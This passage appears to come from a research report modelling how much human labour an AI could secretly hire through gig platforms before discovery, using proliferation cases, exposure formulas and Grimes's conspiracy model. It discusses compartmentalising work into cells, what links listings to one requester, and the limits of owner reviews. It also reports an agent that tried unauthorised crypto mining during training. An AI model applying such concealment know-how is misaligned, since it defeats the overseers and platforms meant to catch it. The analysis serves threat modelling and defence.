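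More recent cases show that covert purchases can succeed when the buyer needs little help afterwards. In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to plead guilty to breaking export controls and to pay more than $140 million. Between 2015 and 2021 it had supplied a Chinese military university on a US export blacklist. The US government believed the university's supercomputers supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The orders used another name, and staff at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary hid the real customer from colleagues, including those responsible for export compliance.

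The seller paid the penalty about four years after the last sales, when the university had already used the tools for years. The university also had its own chip designers and buildings and the protection of the Chinese state, so the purchase filled a gap in an organisation that already worked. The case is a poor example of compartmentation, however, because some of the seller's staff knew who the customer was.

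### Secrecy with a state behind it

The Manhattan Project showed that a large workforce can build something it doesn't understand. It finished two kinds of atomic bomb in about three years, although most of its workers didn't know what they were making.

The young soldiers who worked for Richard Feynman at Los Alamos did much better once they knew the purpose of their calculations, but at Oak Ridge, not knowing the purpose of the work seems to have done little harm. Young women there, many of them just out of high school, watched dials and adjusted knobs on machines that separated uranium. Kenneth Nichols, the army engineer in charge, later recalled that they had outproduced a team of scientists on the same equipment, who kept stopping to find out why a needle had moved. Designers had reduced the operators' job to a routine, and someone who understood the machine was close by when the routine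 failed. The soldiers' work left more room for improvement, so knowing the purpose helped them more.

The government provided guards, censors and fenced towns. It also took over tens of thousands of acres, and it could get scarce materials and bring in the best physicists in the country, who could talk to each other inside the fence.

The important leaks to the Soviet Union came from Fuchs and other scientists at Los Alamos, not from the women who worked the dials. As with the Tinners, the risk came from the people who had to know what the work was for.

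### Which of the missing pieces an AI could supply

Khan's network supplied its customers with parts, saved them time and let many participants deny knowing what they were doing. It did not give Libya a core of trusted experts or a competent organisation to assemble the parts. Libya had a site and a government to protect it, but the protection was weak. In April 2002 Libya moved its centrifuge equipment for security reasons, before it had completed any group of machines.

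An AI could probably take over most of the coordination. It could track hundreds of orders and notice if a shipment lacked an essential part, without relying on middlemen like those who took Libya's money and delivered nothing. No human coordinator would need to know the whole plan, so fewer people could become informers.

An AI could also supply some of the expertise, though this is the least secure part of the comparison. The IAEA worried in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, which makes it easier to copy and use. But Libya told the agency that it had done nothing with its weapon documents, not even checked whether they were credible. An AI might have read them for Libya. The gas laser builders' experience with written instructions gives reason to doubt that the AI could then have talked technicians through work that none of them had done before.

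An AI needs a physical place to assemble the parts, and it can have a company rent a building. This is easy for a lawful business but risky for a covert one, because bringing the parts together undoes much of the secrecy that scattered suppliers provide. An inspector who might learn nothing from a single crate of parts can see what they are for at the assembly site.

State protection is harder still to replace. Khan had the Pakistani government's backing while he built up his suppliers, and his later customers were governments. An AI would have such protection only if a government provided it, and then that government would be building the weapon.

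These cases also make an ordinary secret project look harder than it would be. Intelligence services watch for centrifuge parts, export laws restrict many of them, and few other products require such precise assembly. A hidden buyer who wanted a dozen unremarkable machines in a rented shed would face much less scrutiny, and could hire a local engineer who had built such machines before.

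## How much labour could be commissioned before discovery?

Even an ordinary project in a rented shed needs people to deliver, install and run the machines, and any of these people might tell somebody about the job. How much work an AI could commission before one of them exposed it depends on how many people it can find, how much money it has, and how often a job leads to a report. There are rough figures for workers and prices, but nobody has measured the reporting rate, so the results below show how the answer changes with the inputs and are not forecasts.

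The estimate uses these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Budget | $1 million | Assumed |
| P | Price of one errand | $25 | Measured on one site in February 2026 |
| m | Useful tasks the project needs | Varies | Assumed |
| r | Hires per useful task, counting failures and checks | 1.1 to 3 | Assumed, guided by the earlier error-rate examples |
| n | Total hires, equal to r × m | Varies | Calculated |
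| q | Exposure rate of one hire | 0.01% to 1% | Assumed |
| c | Hires in one cell, a group kept apart from the rest | 10 | Assumed |
| s | Chance that losing one cell exposes the whole project | 10% to 100% | Assumed |

### How many workers there are

The World Bank's *Working Without Borders*, a 2023 report, puts the number of online gig workers between 154 million and 435 million, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force. Researchers got the lower figure by using web scraping and website traffic to estimate how many people had registered on gig platforms, excluding China, and the higher one by surveying internet users in 17 countries. The World Bank warns that no reliable data exist and that the lower figure may be too low. An older study, which the World Bank cites, estimated 48 million workers in 2013 from the revenue and worker numbers of five leading platforms.

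Many of these people do very little gig work. The survey counts 132.5 million "main" gig workers, who either work at least 20 hours a week and earn more than a quarter of their income this way, or work 10 to 19 hours and earn more than half. The total also includes freelancing and micro-tasking (small online jobs such as labelling pictures), as casilli.fr's *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?* (2023) explains. People who do micro-tasks at home may not want jobs that require travel, such as photographing a shop across town.

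There is no comparable count of people who do local errands for strangers. The nearest figure is RentAHuman's claim of more than 787,000 profiles in December. If these were spread evenly over the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, a city of half a million would have about 48. Some of those profiles would belong to people who signed up in February and never came back. There are almost no specialised alternatives. YeckehZaare rechecked two rival markets for hiring people in August 2026 and found no open listings on one and four on the other.

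If anyone anywhere can do the errands, 40,000 hires would take up less than 0.03% of even the World Bank's lower figure. But an AI that needs errands done at one address could run out of willing people nearby long before it runs out of money.

### What a million dollars buys

At $25 each, $1 million pays for 40,000 errands:

B ÷ P = 1,000,000 ÷ 25 = 40,000.

At $20 an hour, $1 million pays for 50,000 hours of work, or 25 people working full-time for a year of 2,000 hours. If an errand takes an hour and a quarter, including travel, that is enough for 40,000 errands.

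The $25 is a median, and Mehta and Deshkumar found offers from $1 to $1,000 per worker, with 37.5% of listings below $10. Secret work may cost more. RentAHuman's $60-an-hour listing for attending job interviews under another person's profile required discretion, and at that rate $1 million buys only about eight person-years. One suspicious listing isn't enough to establish a going rate for secrecy, but people who lend their names or addresses also charge more than people who take photographs.

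None of these sums includes materials, rent or the platform's cut.

### Whether AI agents have money of their own

Holding money is technically easy for an AI agent. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base to Receive, Transfer and Spend Funds* described a new wallet service on Base, a cryptocurrency network built on Ethereum. An agent with such a wallet could pay a worker without a person approving each payment.

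Agents that got their money without help are harder to find. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, an AI that posts on the social network X. According to the consultancy Henley & Partners, the investor Marc Andreessen liked its strange posts and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. An anonymous developer then created a cryptocurrency called GOAT and gave the AI some. The AI promoted the currency, and traders pushed up the price. So an AI's popularity can attract a lot of money, but Truth Terminal's starting funds were gifts, and few agents could repeat a success that depended on being the first of its kind.

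Agents may try to get money without permission. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that researchers affiliated with Alibaba found an agent in training attempting unauthorised cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn coins.

Businesses mostly want AI agents to spend funds that somebody has authorised. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) proposes this arrangement and calls it a mistake to assume that corporate agents will need their own money. Andon Labs did roughly this with Luna. Luna's $100,000 would last about 13 months if the balance kept falling at the rate of the first five months.

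None of these cases shows an agent earning $1 million by honest work and keeping control of the money, so a $1 million budget is an assumption about a future agent or a current one with a rich backer.

### If one report ends the project

Suppose first that any report uncovers everything. The chance that one hire causes no report is 1 − q, so if hires are independent, the chance of discovery after n of them is

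D = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Exposure rate q | Hires until D reaches 5% | Hires until D reaches 50% | Cost of reaching 50%, at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 69 | about $1,700 |
| 0.1% | 51 | 693 | about $17,300 |
| 0.01% | 513 | 6,930 | about $173,000 |

In every row, discovery becomes more likely than not before the AI has spent a fifth of its million dollars. Even at the lowest exposure rate, spending it all on 40,000 errands would produce four reports on average and leave less than a 2% chance of staying hidden. An organiser who wants to keep the chance of discovery to 5% can make only about a thirteenth as many hires as one who accepts a 50% chance.

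The reshipping sites suggest this version is too strict. The busiest one handled 5,996 parcels in nine months. If each parcel had carried a 0.1% chance of ending the whole operation, the site would have had about one chance in 400 of lasting that long. Sites that closed early leave fewer records, so the surviving ones look safer than a typical site. But one in 400 is a very low chance, and it is more likely that the operators usually lost one mule after a complaint and kept the site running.

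### If a report ends only one cell

Now suppose the AI divides the work into cells of ten hires each, and a report uncovers only the cell it comes from. With q at 0.1%, the chance of losing a given cell is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

If each cell of ten hires has a 1% chance of failing, a project of 1,000 hires would lose one of its 100 cells on average, and replacing those ten errands would cost $250. At the same rates, $1 million would buy 4,000 cells, of which about 40 would fail, leaving 99% of the work intact.

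This version overestimates how much labour could be commissioned before discovery, because it treats the cells as if they had different requesters. They all have the same requester, and this leaves traces an investigator can follow.

A shared account is the most obvious link between orders, since a platform that receives a complaint about one can look up the customer's others. Changing the name on the account does little to prevent this. Mehta and Deshkumar could attribute 20 RentAHuman listings to one account despite its three display names, because the site's identifier for the account stayed the same.

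Payments also connect cells, because the money all comes from the same budget. Investigators who have found one suspicious payment can ask where the money came from and where else it went.

Wording can also link listings to each other, though less obviously. Mehta and Deshkumar ran a simple program that groups listings with largely similar titles. Among 303 listings, it found 55 groups of near-duplicates, some of them from a single account. Similar wording doesn't prove a common author, since people copy each other's advertisements, but it gives investigators somewhere to start. An AI that writes thousands of instructions for one project is likely to repeat itself, and copies of the same model may phrase things the same way.

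The work itself can also join cells together, for example when couriers bring parts from ten towns to one shed.

The symbol s allows for these connections. It is the chance that losing one cell exposes all the others. If h is the chance of losing a cell, the chance of discovering the whole project becomes

D = 1 − (1 − s × h)ⁿᐟᶜ, where h = 1 − (1 − q)ᶜ.

With q at 0.1% and 1,000 hires, D is about 63% if s is 100%, 26% if s is 30%, and 9% if s is 10%. When exposure rates are this low, halving s lowers D almost exactly as much as halving q. Compartmentation therefore protects a project only to the extent that the cells are separate.

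### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

Some people on a large project have to know what it is for. The best-known attempt to calculate how long such people keep quiet comes from Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to show that schemes like a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. In his model, N people know a secret, and each has a probability p of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that it is out after t years is

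L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

To estimate p, he used three American scandals and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each became public.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The National Security Agency's PRISM internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
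| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes used the lowest value to favour the conspirators. Even so, only about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% risk of a leak, and about 1,250 for ten years. With the FBI value, the five-year limit falls to about 42 people. Because the main input varies sixtyfold, the model is a poor guide to any particular project.

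In a reader comment beneath the paper, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out that Grimes had put a changing leak rate into a formula for a constant one. As a result, some of his curves show the total chance of exposure falling as conspirators die, which is impossible because an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes accepted the point, and the critic agreed that the error doesn't affect groups of fixed size. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) fixes the error by adding up the changing risk over time.

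Another flaw affects estimates for very large groups. Because φ can't exceed 1, the formula never gives more than one expected leak per unit of time, however many people know, so the result depends on whether time is measured in weeks or years. In 2016 Grimes calculated that 714,000 people hiding a cancer cure would almost certainly fail within 3.2 years. With the weekly leak rate from his 2021 paper, which is the yearly rate divided by 52, the same calculation gives about 56 weeks. For a few hundred people the difference is negligible.

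The data are a bigger weakness. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objects that the headcounts are guesses. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM was the National Security Agency's entire staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds, or even tens, knew about the programme. He adds that Grimes included no small conspiracies and none that are still secret. Counting too many people lowers the estimated chance that any one of them will leak, while studying only exposed secrets raises it. Grimes thinks the first effect is larger, but nobody knows how many secrets were never exposed.

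*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) develops the philosopher M Dentith's objection that many people who work on a secret project don't know there is a secret. This objection matters more for hired labour. Grimes agrees that only those who know enough should count towards N. His p can't stand in for q, because p describes a year of knowing a secret, while q describes one errand by someone who may know nothing about it.

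The model might still apply to an AI's inner circle, such as the 20 people who know the plan and look after the premises, accounts and equipment. Even with the highest p, their chance of a leak in a year would be only 0.5%, which is hard to believe. The risk was much higher in Khan's much smaller circle of experts, where the Tinners cooperated with American officials. Grimes's figures come from salaried government staff, most of whom probably knew nothing, so they are very weak evidence about strangers recruited online.

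Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is exposed later, provided it stays secret long enough. For example, a leak in the seventh month would not stop a project that needed only six months of secrecy.

### Extra hires bring extra risk

So far we have counted one worker per task, but once failures and checks are included, a project with m useful tasks needs r × m hires. In the earlier ten-step example, r was about 1.1 with checking and redoing, and 3 with majority voting.

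Suppose a project needs 1,000 useful errands, q is 0.01%, and a single report ends the project. The chance of discovery is about 10% with one hire per errand and about 26% with three.

### Low, middle and high cases

An AI could commission little work under the low case's assumptions, and a lot under the high case's, before being discovered.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate per errand (q) | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
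| Exposure rate per week of skilled work | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that one lost cell exposes the rest (s) | 100% | 30% | 10% |
| Hires per useful task (r) | 3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The estimate covers a single $25 errand, a simple service that needs 1,000 such errands over a year, and a skilled project that needs six people for 50 weeks, or 300 person-weeks. Skilled work costs $40 an hour, or $1,600 a week. A week of skilled work has ten times the exposure rate of an errand, because the worker spends 40 hours seeing the site and talking to colleagues. The skilled team works at one site, so a report about any member exposes the whole project and s is 100% in every case. A single errand also has an s of 100%, because there are no other cells to protect.

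| Chance of staying hidden (total wages) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One errand | 97% ($75) | more than 99% ($38) | more than 99% ($28) |
| 1,000 errands in a year | almost nil ($75,000) | 64% ($37,500) | 99% ($27,500) |
| Skilled project of 300 person-weeks | almost nil ($1.44 million) | 1% ($720,000) | 72% ($528,000) |

A single errand is safe in every case. The repeated service ranges from almost certain discovery to almost certain secrecy, so predicting whether an AI could run one covertly requires knowing q and s. The skilled project has a poor chance of staying hidden in the middle case, even though its wages fit within the budget. A project can also stay hidden and still fail, and the table doesn't account for work that nobody on the team knows how to do.

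The figures for skilled labour may be too pessimistic, because they treat each week as a new, independent risk of exposure. Someone who has worked in the shed for ten weeks without reporting it probably won't report it in the eleventh. If the risk depended on the person rather than the time worked, and each of six workers had a 10% chance of ever exposing the project, the project would stay hidden 53% of the time (0.9⁶). An AI that kept a small, contented team might therefore do much better than one that kept replacing its workers, as the reshipping sites did.

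In other respects the estimate is too optimistic. It treats reports as independent, but a platform that has received one complaint will look harder at the next listing. A neighbour or inspector can also notice the shed even if no worker reports it.

### Which input moves the answer most

In the middle case, the chance of discovery reaches 50% after about 1,500 useful errands. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

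| Input changed | Range | Useful errands before discovery reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rate (q) | 1% to 0.01% | 160 to 15,400 |
| Chance that one lost cell exposes the rest (s) | 100% to 10% | 460 to 4,600 |
| Hires per useful task (r) | 3 to 1.1 | 770 to 2,100 |

The exposure rate matters most, partly because its assumed range is the widest, since there is so little evidence about it. A platform could learn something about the rate by posting harmless but odd errands and counting how many workers report them, though this would measure only one kind of report.

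The budget is the limit only in the high case, where $1 million runs out after about 36,000 useful errands and the chance of discovery is still about a third. In the middle case, reaching 1,500 useful errands costs about $58,000, or $232,000 at $100 per hire. If the low or middle case is closer to the truth, giving an AI more money would do little to increase the work it could commission secretly.

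The exposure rate also depends on what workers see. A worker who photographs a shopfront sees nothing to report, so q for that errand could be far below 0.01%, but the same AI could have a high q for a task that involves a stranger's bank account. A few alarming tasks can account for nearly all of a project's risk, and an average q across the project doesn't show this.

### When there is nothing to discover

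If a company hires openly, it can keep operating after a worker tells a journalist that the boss is an AI. Andon Labs, for example, publishes that fact itself. Setting q to zero in the formula leaves the budget as the only limit, and a business that covers its costs can renew its budget every year. A firm that spends $10 million a year on wages at $20 an hour can employ 250 people full-time for as long as it covers its costs.

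The owner is the main check on such an employer, so discovery depends mainly on how likely the owner is to notice something wrong and act on it. Suppose an AI-run firm starts placing orders that serve a harmful purpose, and each careful review has a 50% chance of catching them. An owner who reviews the firm's orders once a year has a 50% chance of catching the problem within the year, and quarterly reviews raise that to about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴) if the reviews are independent. They may not be, because an owner who didn't understand an order in March may not understand it in June either.
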